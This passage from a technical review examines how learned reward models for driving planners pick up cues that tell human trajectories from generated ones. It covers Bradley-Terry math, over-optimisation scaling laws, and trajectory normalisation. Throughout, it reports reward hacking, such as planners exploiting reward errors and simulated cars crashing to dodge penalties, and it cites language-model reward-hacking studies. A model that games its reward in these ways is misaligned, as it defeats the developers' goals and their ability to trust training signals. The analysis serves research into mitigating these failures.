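| Progress only | 304 of 503 | 60.4% | 0.42 |

The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the weight that a reward model would learn if it could detect only the source. With $a = 1$, a vocabulary trajectory in the first group would have to be 2.40 units better than the human one to tie.

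Human trajectories won so often in the test pairs that Song and colleagues labelled all 2,626 lane-against-progress training pairs as human-preferred without judging them individually. For these pairs $p = 1$, so $b$ has no upper limit. GPT-5 labelled the 1,938 progress-only training pairs. It had agreed with the researcher on 82% of the test pairs of this type.

If the human had always been the one to leave the lane, a model could have learned to prefer whichever trajectory did so. To prevent this, the team added mirror pairs in which the human keeps to the lane and the vocabulary trajectory leaves it. This balances lane keeping but not source, because the human trajectory is preferred in the mirror pairs too. In the progress-only pairs, the human is always slower, so a bonus for human trajectories and a preference for caution would explain the labels equally well.

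The researchers fine-tuned the judge, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, on explanations written by GPT-5 and then trained it with reinforcement learning. It agreed with the human label on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 64.8% for a conventional classifier trained on the same data and 41.4% for EPDMS. But a rule that always picked the human trajectory would agree with the label on 912 of 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%, so high accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence that a model understands driving.

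These numbers illustrate the risk but do not show that DriveCritic's model has the fault. The human trajectories may win because they are better, and a model that always chose by source would have scored slightly higher than this one did. The model receives the trajectories drawn on a map instead of as coordinates, which probably hides centimetre-scale jitter. But it also receives each trajectory's progress score, which is enough to identify the human one in the progress-only pairs. The model chooses between two trajectories directly instead of giving each one a reward, so the values of $b$ describe the data and not the model's weights.

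### Experiments with mixed pairs

Mixed pairs are attractive because a developer who assumes that the recording is always better can label them without anyone comparing the trajectories. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, Tian and Goel (2025) timed five people as they ranked pairs of simulated traffic scenes. A comparison took 0.7 seconds on average with one road user in the scene and 42.1 seconds with eighty. At that rate, one person would need about 633 days to label the data for their experiments. Judging a single planner's trajectory may be closer to the quick end of this range, although a careful safety judgement surely takes longer than 0.7 seconds.

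Tian and Goel also ran the most direct test of this fault in driving. They trained a discriminator to tell recorded motion from the output of their model, which simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds. It was right 83% of the time on held-out data. They then used it to rank pairs of generated scenes, as a reward model would. It tended to prefer smooth trajectories to zig-zagging ones, even when the smooth ones showed unnatural behaviour such as vehicles stuck on the road. In one example, it gave a scene with human-like but zig-zagging traffic a 0.19 probability of being recorded, and a smooth scene with unnatural behaviour 0.88. Recorded motion is mostly smooth, whereas vehicle dynamics don't constrain the model's output, so the discriminator had learned to treat smoothness as a sign of a recording. The paper doesn't report how often the ranking was wrong.

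In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the simulation model on 16 pairs per scene, made in one of two ways. In the mixed pairs, the recording was the winner and a generated scene was the loser. The other pairs contained two generated scenes, and the recording was used only to choose the winner, which was the scene closer to it in collisions, distance to the road edge, clearance, control effort and speed.

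| Training pairs | Ranking accuracy | Realism | Position error of closest sample (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | not reported | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Recorded against generated | 0.52 | 0.720 | 1.539 |
| Generated against generated | 0.84 | 0.739 | 1.413 |

Ranking accuracy measures how often the model assigns a higher likelihood to the better of two generated scenes. After training on mixed pairs, it was barely above chance. This comparison favours training on generated pairs, because the distance used to label them also determines which scene counts as better in the test. The realism score also favours them, because it uses the same features as that distance. Position error is a more independent measure. It was also worse after training on mixed pairs, but neither method improved it over the starting model.

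The poor result with mixed pairs may have another cause. The simulation model had already trained on the recordings, so it assigned them much higher probabilities than its own samples. Tian and Goel fine-tuned it directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, so it could lower its loss by making the recordings even more likely without learning to rank its samples. A separate reward model cannot lower its loss this way, so the discriminator test is better evidence about reward models, although it is less quantitative.

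Research on language models has found a similar problem and measured it more extensively. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts and trained six models on them. When GPT-4o wrote every winning answer and the model being trained wrote every losing one, a linear classifier could separate winners from losers almost perfectly. The training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, as the calculation predicts for a cue that always identifies the winner.

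But the resulting models were less safe. One of them, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts designed to elicit them. When a reward model picked the winner instead, the figure was 10% if Llama-2-7B had written both answers and 25% if the answers came from eleven models. The 25% result suggests that labelling by source did more damage than mixing sources, though the sets of answers also differed in other ways. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, so the decline was specific to safety.

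*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) also warns of reward hacking when a reward model learns to separate demonstrations from a language model's own answers. As Tian and Goel describe it, the paper's remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the demonstrations and use the copy's answers as winners and the original model's as losers, so that both come from closely related models. The method assumes that the copy's answer is always better, which can still be wrong for individual pairs.

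### When recognising the source is the task

In adversarial imitation learning, telling human from generated behaviour is the explicit purpose of the reward. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. A discriminator learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from the current planner's behaviour, while the planner learns to make the two indistinguishable. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the reward

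$$r(\tau) = \ln D(\tau) - \ln\big(1 - D(\tau)\big)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that trajectory $\tau$ is human. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible discriminator is $D = d_H/(d_H + d_G)$, where $d_H$ and $d_G$ are the probability densities of $\tau$ among human and generated trajectories. The reward is then $\ln(d_H/d_G)$.

A Bradley-Terry model ends up with the same reward if the human trajectory wins every mixed pair. Given two trajectories A and B, one human and one generated, the probability that A is the human one is

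$$\frac{d_H(A)\,d_G(B)}{d_H(A)\,d_G(B) + d_H(B)\,d_G(A)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{d_H(A)}{d_G(A)} - \ln\frac{d_H(B)}{d_G(B)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r = \ln(d_H/d_G)$, up to a constant for each scene. A developer who always labels the recording as the winner is therefore training a discriminator. Even a cue that only partly separates the two sources affects the reward. If 60% of recordings but only 20% of generated trajectories are smooth, and nothing else separates them, smooth trajectories get a reward of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and the others get $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. Smooth trajectories therefore get a bonus of 1.79, whether or not the driving is good.

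This kind of reward is legitimate when the goal is to resemble people, as in simulated traffic that must react to a self-driving car as real drivers would. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses AIRL for this purpose. The method adds noise to the recorded actions to match the randomness of the simulated drivers, which makes that randomness less useful for telling the two sources apart.

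Konstantinidis and colleagues also had to deal with a form of reward hacking. The discriminator usually recognises the simulated drivers, so their average reward is negative, and a simulated car can avoid further penalties by crashing or leaving the road. Earlier work had added a constant of 5 to every reward to make survival worthwhile. They instead adjusted the constant during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. For an existing model, this reduced the collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. Their own model had a collision rate of 0.38% on both, compared with about 14% for a version trained only to copy recorded actions. If they set the target too high, the cars still drove safely but moved further from the recorded behaviour. GRPO on fixed-length trajectories does not have this problem, because a constant added to every reward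 cancels out.

AIRL also keeps retraining its discriminator, so once the planner's trajectories become as smooth as the recordings, smoothness no longer distinguishes them and the bonus for it disappears. A reward model that is trained once on preference pairs and then frozen still adds the bonus.

Even with a suitable goal, a discriminator can misjudge realism. Tian and Goel also wanted realistic traffic, but their discriminator still ranked smooth but unnatural scenes above more human-like ones. *SPACeR* (2025) trains for realism without a discriminator by rewarding actions that are likely under a reference model trained on human driving. Developers can also combine a human-likeness reward with a separate task reward, as *Stack more levels* (2026) does for agents that play Mario, so that a discriminator doesn't have to represent everything they want.

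Human-likeness is at best part of good driving. A safe manoeuvre that people rarely choose has a low $d_H$ and can receive a low reward for that reason alone, even if it is better than what the human driver did. This argument does not apply to the discriminator in *RAD-2* (2026), which learns from the safety and efficiency of closed-loop driving rather than from the difference between human and generated trajectories.

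## How the planner exploits the reward model's errors

A source cue in a reward model does damage only once a planner trains against it. Among samples that drive equally well, GRPO then favours the one that looks most human. A sample that drives better than another but looks less human gets a higher reward only if its lead in quality is larger than the other's bonus for looking human.

The calculations in this section are derivations, not experimental results. Nearly all the driving experiments used formula-based rewards or scorers trained to imitate those rewards, and the rest of the evidence comes from video, image and text generation.

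### A group in which the ranking reverses

Suppose the car has to pass a parked van, and the planner samples four trajectories that differ in how much room they leave. The learned reward is $q + 2.40\,s$, where $q$ is driving quality and $s$ is the network's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how human the trajectory looks. The weight of 2.40 is the one that fits DriveCritic's lane-against-progress pairs, but the other numbers are illustrative.

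| Trajectory | Gap to van | $q$ | $s$ | Learned reward | Advantage from $q$ alone | Advantage from learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 m | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.24 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | 1.2 m | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.46 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.9 m | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.68 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.6 m | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.90 | −1.34 | +1.34 |

The cue here is smoothness, and the narrowest pass is the smoothest. The update therefore strengthens D most and weakens A most, when it should do the opposite. The learned rewards differ only slightly, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large as they would be with a correct reward, so a developer watching the training statistics would see nothing unusual.

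In another group the widest pass might be the smoothest, so some of these errors cancel over many scenes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the reward is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The share of any reward gain that is real is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

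If quality and the cue bonus both have a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group, half of the gain in reward comes from quality, and the reward misorders 25% of pairs. If the standard deviation of quality drops to 0.1 while that of the bonus stays at 0.5, only 4% of the gain comes from quality, and the reward misorders 44% of pairs. Imitation-trained planners often produce samples this similar in quality.

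Under this formula, driving still improves, but slowly. It gets worse only if the cue conflicts with quality. Smoothness probably conflicts with quality in emergencies, since a hard stop for a pedestrian has high jerk and resembles very little of the recorded driving. The average score over ordinary scenes could then rise while the planner gets worse at handling rare emergencies.

### Leaving the range of the training data

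The bonus for looking like a recording cancels out once every sample looks equally human, but a reward network can keep rewarding smoothness beyond the human level because nothing makes it stop there. For example, if roughness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 around a mean of 0.4 in recordings and 0.6 in generated trajectories, the ideal Bradley-Terry reward for always preferring the recording, $\ln(d_H/d_G)$, is $10 - 20x$ at roughness $x$. A typical recording gets 2, a typical generated trajectory gets −2, and a perfectly smooth trajectory gets 10. The planner can produce a perfectly smooth trajectory by holding speed and direction regardless of what is ahead.

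Almost no training trajectory has near-zero roughness, so no preference label has tested the score there. When a planner leaves the range of the data, its score depends on how the network extrapolates. This failure differs from copying human surface features, where the training pairs support the bonus and removing the cue from those pairs would remove the bonus. Extrapolation can cause the failure without any source cue, even in a reward model trained only on generated pairs.

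The closest driving evidence of this failure comes from search rather than training. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen, learned scorers to search for high-scoring trajectories. Its method, TOAD, samples 64 trajectories around the planner's own choice, keeps the best eight, samples again around those, and repeats. Scorers trained on a fixed trajectory vocabulary ranked trajectories from that vocabulary well but did much worse on others, and searching with them gave worse driving scores than not searching. With a scorer trained on freely generated trajectories, the search raised the scores of all seven planners tested, including DiffusionDrive's PDMS from 88.1 to 92.2.

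So optimising against a learned score can work. But these scorers learned to predict a rule-based score. The search also stayed close to the planner's proposals, because further away it could find trajectories that the scorer "rates highly but cannot truly judge". Reinforcement learning changes the planner itself and can move its trajectories much further from the original proposals.

Driving scores are also hard to extrapolate because they can change abruptly with small changes in the path. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows a scene in which two requested endpoints 5 cm apart lead to paths with a PDMS of 100 and 0. A network whose predictions vary smoothly must be badly wrong about at least one of these paths. The jitter in the earlier calculations is also 5 cm, so a planner can cause such a jump in score by changing little more than the jitter in its path.

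### A higher score and worse driving

In Zhu and colleagues' *Beyond the Benchmark*, reinforcement learning raised the planner's open-loop score but lowered its closed-loop success. Most of the gain came from comfort, which was the easiest part of the score to raise. Comfort rose from 0.411 to 0.552, while progress fell from 0.908 to 0.896.

The researchers then used the same rules to score the path that the simulated car ends up driving, rather than the path in any single plan. Starting from a recorded frame, the planner makes a plan, the car drives the first part of it, and the planner plans again from the resulting speed and position. The camera images still come from the recording.

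| Reward in reinforcement learning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Score of the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Score of the executed path | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| Executed path, plus a human speed range | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The planner with the lowest open-loop score in this table succeeded 16 percentage points more often than the one with the highest. Zhu and colleagues also compared the released planner with two versions trained on whole-plan scores. Among events where one planner succeeded and the other failed, the whole-plan score ranked the successful planner higher in 43% and 49% of cases in the two comparisons, no better than chance. The executed-path score ranked it higher in 73% and 69%.

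The reward here was a formula, so it had no preference pairs from which to learn cues to whether a trajectory was generated or human. The drop to 78.1% is therefore no evidence of how strongly a planner would exploit such cues. A blind spot in a learned reward should still survive training in the same way. A learned reward that scores a whole plan at once will also miss errors in the opening unless its labels reflect them, and they probably don't. An opening that is 0.7 m/s too fast adds about 37 cm before the next replanning step, which a person comparing two four-second paths is unlikely to notice.

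Scoring the executed path could also help a learned reward model, but only if the model's training data included executed paths. Otherwise, the model would be scoring paths unlike those it was trained on.

Much of the same team had earlier measured one such blind spot in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). PDMS gives no weight to driving in the correct direction, so they shifted trajectories sideways into oncoming lanes and kept 42 pairs that matched on everything PDMS does measure. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 m against the traffic direction, but the mean score changed by only 0.00002. Reinforcement learning raised PDMS for two sizes of ReCogDrive but slightly reduced their compliance with the driving direction. The same happened when TOAD optimised for the highest predicted score. NoRD, a planner restricted to a vocabulary of human-derived trajectories,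 improved on both measures. Formulas based on human ratings also have gaps. RFS, for example, left some moments unchecked until Lu and colleagues corrected this before training on it.

### Whether looking more human does harm

Learning to look human sometimes does a planner no harm and may even improve it, because smooth paths are pleasant and other road users find familiar behaviour easier to predict. *When the Score Becomes the Target* smoothed the output of DiffusionDriveV2, which removed 70–74% of the jitter in its headings and changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01. A planner that merely learned to do this smoothing itself would get a higher reward while driving about as well as before.

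There is also a case for some pull towards human driving, because rule-based rewards can push planners away from it. The study compared planners before and after reinforcement learning under two ways of executing a plan. A tracking controller follows the plan as well as a simple vehicle model can, which filters out roughness. Playback moves the car exactly as the plan says. Jitter comes from ordinary NAVSIM scenes and the score changes from 288 difficult closed-loop ones:

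| Planner | Heading jitter (radians), before → after | Score change with controller | Score change with playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | 0.50 → 1.69 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | 0.64 → 1.56 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.48 → 0.55 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.99 → 0.78 | +0.186 | +0.156 |

The two ReCogDrive planners' trajectories became much rougher, and their gains turned into losses when no controller corrected the trajectories. NoRD's trajectories became smoother, and it kept its gain. Qwen-Drive had the largest reversal even though its jitter hardly changed, so these results don't show that human-looking plans transfer better. Under playback, Qwen-Drive repeatedly planned to slow down and then planned a higher speed at the next replanning step, which a reward for smooth headings would not have detected.

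*Beyond the Benchmark* uses a more useful kind of human-likeness, based on how much human drivers change speed over the part of a plan that the car executes. Zhu and colleagues measured the human range and multiplied the driving reward by a factor that drops from 1 to 0.5 as the planner leaves it. If the executed part is unsafe, the factor is 0.5 even when the speed change is within the human range. Closed-loop success rose by only 0.8 points, about two runs out of 270, but the open-loop score recovered from 0.763 to 0.785.

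Rewarding a planner for looking more human is therefore safe when the feature affects the ride and cannot outweigh safety. A bonus hidden in a Bradley-Terry model guarantees neither condition, and in the van example it was large enough to outweigh the risk of a 60 cm gap. Even a harmless bonus takes up part of every update that could have improved the driving.

### Score spikes among good samples

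The Bradley-Terry loss requires good samples to score above bad ones but doesn't limit how much scores differ among good samples. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that this lets a reward model score some good samples far above others because of a shortcut feature. In video generation, which they study, the generator then converges on those high-scoring samples. A driving reward model that favours recordings could likewise score sound trajectories that resemble recordings far above other sound ones, and the planner could then converge on them.

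Their remedy is to add tied pairs. Annotators mark each video as pass or fail on one criterion, and training uses pass–fail pairs as usual together with pairs of two passes. The loss for a tie, with $\Delta$ the difference between the two rewards, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The team doesn't label two failures as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

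Tied pairs change which samples GRPO strengthens. Suppose a group has one bad sample with a reward of −2 and three good ones with rewards of 1, 1 and 4. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the update strengthens only the sample whose reward spiked to 4. If ties have pulled the good rewards together to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the advantages become −1.73, +0.52, +0.58 and +0.63, and the update strengthens all three good samples about equally. Lian and colleagues observed smaller advantages for top-ranked samples in their training runs. Ties protect against spikes in this way only if the group contains a bad sample. If all the samples are good, dividing by the standard deviation makes the small differences between their rewards large again.

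| Reward model | Accuracy on preferences | Human fidelity of videos | Motion quality of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training of the generator | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass–fail pairs only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With tied pairs | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The reward models were almost equally accurate, yet the one with tied pairs improved human fidelity about twice as much. Too much flattening can also do harm. When the team added a loss that pushed rewards towards pass or fail values, accuracy stayed at 78.3%, but the average gap between winners and losers shrank by a fifth and motion quality dropped to 0.115. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that for language models, too, a reward model's accuracy may not predict how useful it is in reinforcement learning. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*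 (2026) hypothesises that less accurate image reward models are easier to exploit. That is plausible, but the video results show that reward models with about the same accuracy can still differ in how easily they are exploited.

In driving, tie labels could directly reduce the source bonus $b$. Suppose recordings win 80% of the mixed pairs that have a winner, which gives $b = 1.39$ if quality doesn't predict which trajectory wins. If annotators call half of all mixed pairs a tie, and each tie counts as half a win, the recordings' share drops to 65% and $b$ to 0.62. Ties between two good generated trajectories would also help, because they penalise reward differences caused by jitter among the kind of samples that GRPO compares. The drawback is that a tie label also erases real differences, such as whether the gap to a cyclist is adequate or generous.

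Image generators show what a planner might do if nobody smooths out the erroneous peaks in its reward model. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against a learned reward while tracking a separate preference score not used in training. Both scores rose at first. Later the separate score stalled or fell, and the generator began adding people that the prompts had not asked for and drifting towards an anime style. The reward model tended to score images with people more highly. Like a smooth path in driving, both features are acceptable in themselves but wrong as a goal. Penalties for moving away from the original generator delayed the problem.

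Finding such a pattern and retraining the reward model on it may not be enough to prevent hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) covers counselling and creative writing by language models. In that work, retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours barely changed its accuracy (78.5% and 78.6%) and did not prevent hacking. Adding penalties and updating them throughout training worked better.

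### Over-optimisation curves

Since 2022, researchers have measured how true quality rises and then falls as a model is trained against a learned reward. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used it to label pairs of text responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true result.

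They measured the amount of optimisation as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the original. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

and for picking the best of $n$ samples it followed $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$. The constants depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for reinforcement learning at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. With best-of-$n$ the gain is gone at twice the peak distance. The proxy's own score gives no warning, because it keeps rising past the peak.

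Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. In their account, independent noise and features that accompany quality without causing it reduce the initial gain, and so affect $\alpha$. A source cue falls into this category as long as the planner only copies it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the later decline, and so $\beta$, to outputs unlike the proxy's training data.

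*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, and correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation. Removing jitter may therefore not be enough to stop it in a driving planner. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the permitted divergence should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

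Only parts of such a curve are available for driving. The best example is from Gen-Drive, where performance rises and then falls over 2,000 training steps. The constants from language models don't transfer to planners, so a developer has to find the peak by running closed-loop tests at intervals during training.

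## Giving both trajectories of a pair the same processing

A reward model cannot learn a source cue that its inputs do not contain. Normalisation tries to remove such cues by sending both trajectories of a pair through the same function $N$, which might resample them, smooth them or replace them with standard shapes. The reward then depends only on the processed trajectory:

$$r = r_\phi\big(x, N(\tau)\big)$$

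The two trajectories can still differ after the same function $N$ is applied to both, and any function that removes a cue may also remove information about the driving. Which function is used therefore matters more than whether one is used at all.

### What driving research has tested

No published driving study appears to have normalised human and generated trajectories before pairing them and measured the effect. Several studies use a related operation for another purpose.

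In the first version of their paper on human feedback, Li and colleagues convert positions into displacements before adding noise, so that the spread of values is more even across waypoints. This step prepares recorded trajectories for the denoiser, not pairs for a reward model. In *Drive As You Like*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) use "normalise" to mean putting speed, acceleration, jerk and following distance on a common scale before adding them up into a reward.

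*HAD-Gen* (2025) comes closer to the problem because it learns a reward by comparing recorded trajectories with alternatives generated from a polynomial formula. The learning rule raises the weight of any feature that is higher in the recordings than in the alternatives. Measurement noise can make a recording's computed jerk higher than that of any polynomial alternative. The learned reward could therefore favour jerk unless the recording is first fitted with the same polynomial formula.

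With so little direct evidence, the case for each operation rests mostly on calculation:

| Operation | Source cue it removes | Driving information it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Common time step, horizon and frame | Number and spacing of points, reference point | Motion between the points and after the horizon |
| Scaling each time step | None, if both sources share the constants | None |
| Three-point average | Part of the jitter | Much of a short swerve or sharp stop |
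| Fitted curve | Nearly all roughness | Manoeuvres that the curve cannot represent |
| Tracking with a vehicle model | Jitter, impossible turns, mismatched headings | Faults in the plan that the controller corrects |
| Nearest vocabulary trajectory | All small differences in shape | Small but important gaps to other road users |

### A common time step, horizon and frame

The safest way to match two time steps is to keep only the points that both formats share. To match NAVSIM's format, a developer can keep every other WOD-E2E point and drop the last second, which needs no interpolation and so creates no artifacts. However, for a car travelling at 15 m/s, this removes the last 15 m of the path, which may include the crossing it was about to enter.

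Adding points to a trajectory is riskier than removing them. With linear interpolation, a new point halfway between two waypoints averages their errors, so independent noise of 5 cm falls to 3.5 cm at the new point. The noise then alternates between two levels along the path, and if only the generated trajectory needed extra points, it can be identified by this pattern. A developer who has to interpolate should first reduce the recording to the planner's coarser time step and then interpolate both trajectories.

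A coarse time step also leaves gaps that a planner can exploit. Lu and colleagues modified the Rater Feedback Score for training, but even their version uses only five of the twenty waypoints, so the other fifteen don't directly affect the reward.

Both trajectories also have to describe the same point on the car. Converting from the rear axle to a centre 1.5 m further forward requires the heading, and an error of 2° in a generated heading moves the converted point 5 cm sideways. Recorded headings are usually less noisy, so it is better to convert the recording to the planner's reference point. If the reward model takes headings as input, the developer can recompute them from the positions for both trajectories, which removes any disagreement between heading and path. The recomputed headings are unreliable near standstill. At 0.2 m/s, the car moves only 10 cm between waypoints half a second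 apart, and 5 cm of position noise can change the computed heading by tens of degrees.

### Scaling each time step

Positions four seconds ahead vary by tens of metres between scenes, while the first waypoint varies by only a few. To give a network inputs of similar size, developers often standardise every time step:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{s_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of waypoint $i$ over the dataset. If both sources share these constants, the scaling is reversible and removes no source cue. The ideal reward for pairs that the recording always wins was $\ln(d_H/d_G)$, the log ratio of the two sources' densities. A reversible operation changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The displacements of Li and colleagues are also reversible, because adding them up recovers the positions. Such operations may still make a cue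 easier or harder for a real network to learn.

Standardising each source with its own constants often removes differences that reflect real driving faults. The planner that Zhu and colleagues studied started its plans about 0.7 m/s too fast, which puts the waypoint at half a second 35 cm too far ahead. If the developer standardises generated trajectories by their own mean, this average offset disappears and the reward model can no longer detect the fault.

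### Smoothing

The simplest filter replaces each waypoint with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

$$y_i = \frac{x_{i-1} + x_i + x_{i+1}}{3}$$

The acceleration computed from the averaged points is

$$\frac{y_{i+1} - 2y_i + y_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2} = \frac{x_{i+2} - x_{i+1} - x_{i-1} + x_{i-2}}{3\,\Delta t^2}$$

The squared weights now sum to 4/9 instead of 6, so the acceleration error is $\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma/\Delta t^2$. With 5 cm of independent noise and 0.5 s steps, the error falls from 0.49 to 0.13 m/s².

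The same filter also smooths the recording. If the recording's noise is 1 cm, its acceleration error falls from 0.10 to 0.03 m/s², so the generated trajectory is five times as rough as the recording both before and after averaging. On a steady stretch of road, where the true acceleration is close to zero, the best possible classifier could identify the source from a single acceleration value 82% of the time in both cases, and more often from several values. The 82% figure assumes normally distributed errors and equal numbers of each kind of trajectory. A real network may well find the weaker signal harder to learn, so averaging could help in practice, but this calculation does not guarantee it.

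The filter also weakens real manoeuvres. A car might move 1 m sideways to avoid a fallen box, stay there for two waypoints and move back, with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². Averaging reduces the offset to 67 cm and the peak acceleration to 1.3 m/s². The emergency swerve's acceleration shrinks by a factor of 3, almost as much as the noise, which shrinks by a factor of 3.7.

Fitting a curve with few parameters hides the source of a trajectory better. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients for eight waypoints, so both trajectories come out smooth. The remaining noise looks like a slightly different choice of speed or direction. With 5 cm of noise, the acceleration error is 0.03 m/s² in the middle of the path and 0.18 m/s² at the last waypoint. But the fit also shrinks the swerve around the box to 55 cm. Adding coefficients preserves more of both the swerve and the noise, until the curve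 passes through every waypoint and removes neither.

A developer can also match the two sources by adding noise to the recording. Konstantinidis and colleagues similarly add noise to recorded actions in their traffic simulation. In the example above, adding 4.9 cm of independent noise would give the recording the same noise level as the generated trajectory. The match holds only for the planner that the developer measured, and reinforcement learning can change a planner's noise. Adding 10 cm of noise to both trajectories depends less on an exact match. It lowers the classifier's accuracy on a single value from 82% to 53%, but it also hides real differences in acceleration of less than about 1 m/s².

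### Tracking with a vehicle model

A developer could also pass both trajectories of a preference pair through a controller and a simple vehicle model, as NAVSIM does before scoring a plan. The usual choice is a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

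Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. In every path that satisfies these equations, the heading matches the direction of travel, and a limit on $\delta$ excludes turns that are too tight for the car. The controller also removes much of the jitter, because it cannot react to every small kink.

The recorded human trajectory has to go through the same simulation as the generated one. If only the generated trajectory were simulated, it would lag slightly behind its plan, as tracked paths do, and the lag would become a new cue to its source.

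The loss of detail from tracking is easier to justify than the loss from a smoothing filter. If a plan contains an impossible turn, the simulated car runs wide, and the reward model scores the path it actually drove. This is appropriate as long as the real car has a similar controller. If the real controller is slower, or passes more of the jitter on to the passengers, the reward model will fail to detect faults that matter on the road.

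The simulated vehicles of Konstantinidis and colleagues follow a kinematic bicycle model, but the discriminator still usually distinguishes their behaviour from recorded driving. It evaluates each action together with the situation, so it may be detecting decisions that a person would not make rather than leftover artifacts. Processing the coordinates would not remove that difference.

### Replacing both trajectories with the nearest standard one

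A more drastic option is to replace each trajectory with its nearest neighbour in a shared vocabulary. *HAD* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to compute rewards, although the aim was speed. Before training, it calculates and stores the rule-based scores of 8,192 vocabulary trajectories. During reinforcement learning, each trajectory the planner generates receives the stored scores of the closest vocabulary trajectory. The time per reward fell from 0.2449 to 0.0042 seconds, and the whole training run from 64.4 to 13.6 hours.

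All trajectories with the same nearest neighbour get the same reward, so most jitter, rounding and small kinks don't affect it. Adding reinforcement learning with this coarse lookup still raised the planner's EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's score, from 87.3 to 88.6. These were rule-based scores, and nobody seems to have tried using the lookup to counter source cues in a learned reward. To do so, a developer would replace both trajectories of every pair with their nearest neighbours and train the reward model on the replacements.

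The choice of vocabulary entry could still reveal the source. Suppose that in one kind of scene, 2% of recordings but only 1% of generated trajectories map to the same entry. If the recording wins every mixed pair, the reward for that entry is $\ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69$, whether or not the manoeuvre is good. Replacement therefore removes cues in the fine shape of a path, but the reward can still favour whatever people do most often.

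Looking up a trajectory's reward from its nearest vocabulary entry also removes detail that can separate a safe path from a collision. A pass that leaves a cyclist 60 cm of room may share an entry with one that leaves 90 cm. In the scene that Rao and colleagues describe, where endpoints 5 cm apart lead to scores of 100 and 0, a lookup could easily return the wrong score. Near the border between two entries, a few centimetres of jitter can still switch a trajectory from one reward to another, though there is no reason to expect the switch to favour the smoother path. A trajectory unlike anything in the vocabulary still has a nearest neighbour, so an impossible path can receive the score of a sensible one. A limit on the distance to the neighbour would catch the worst of these cases.

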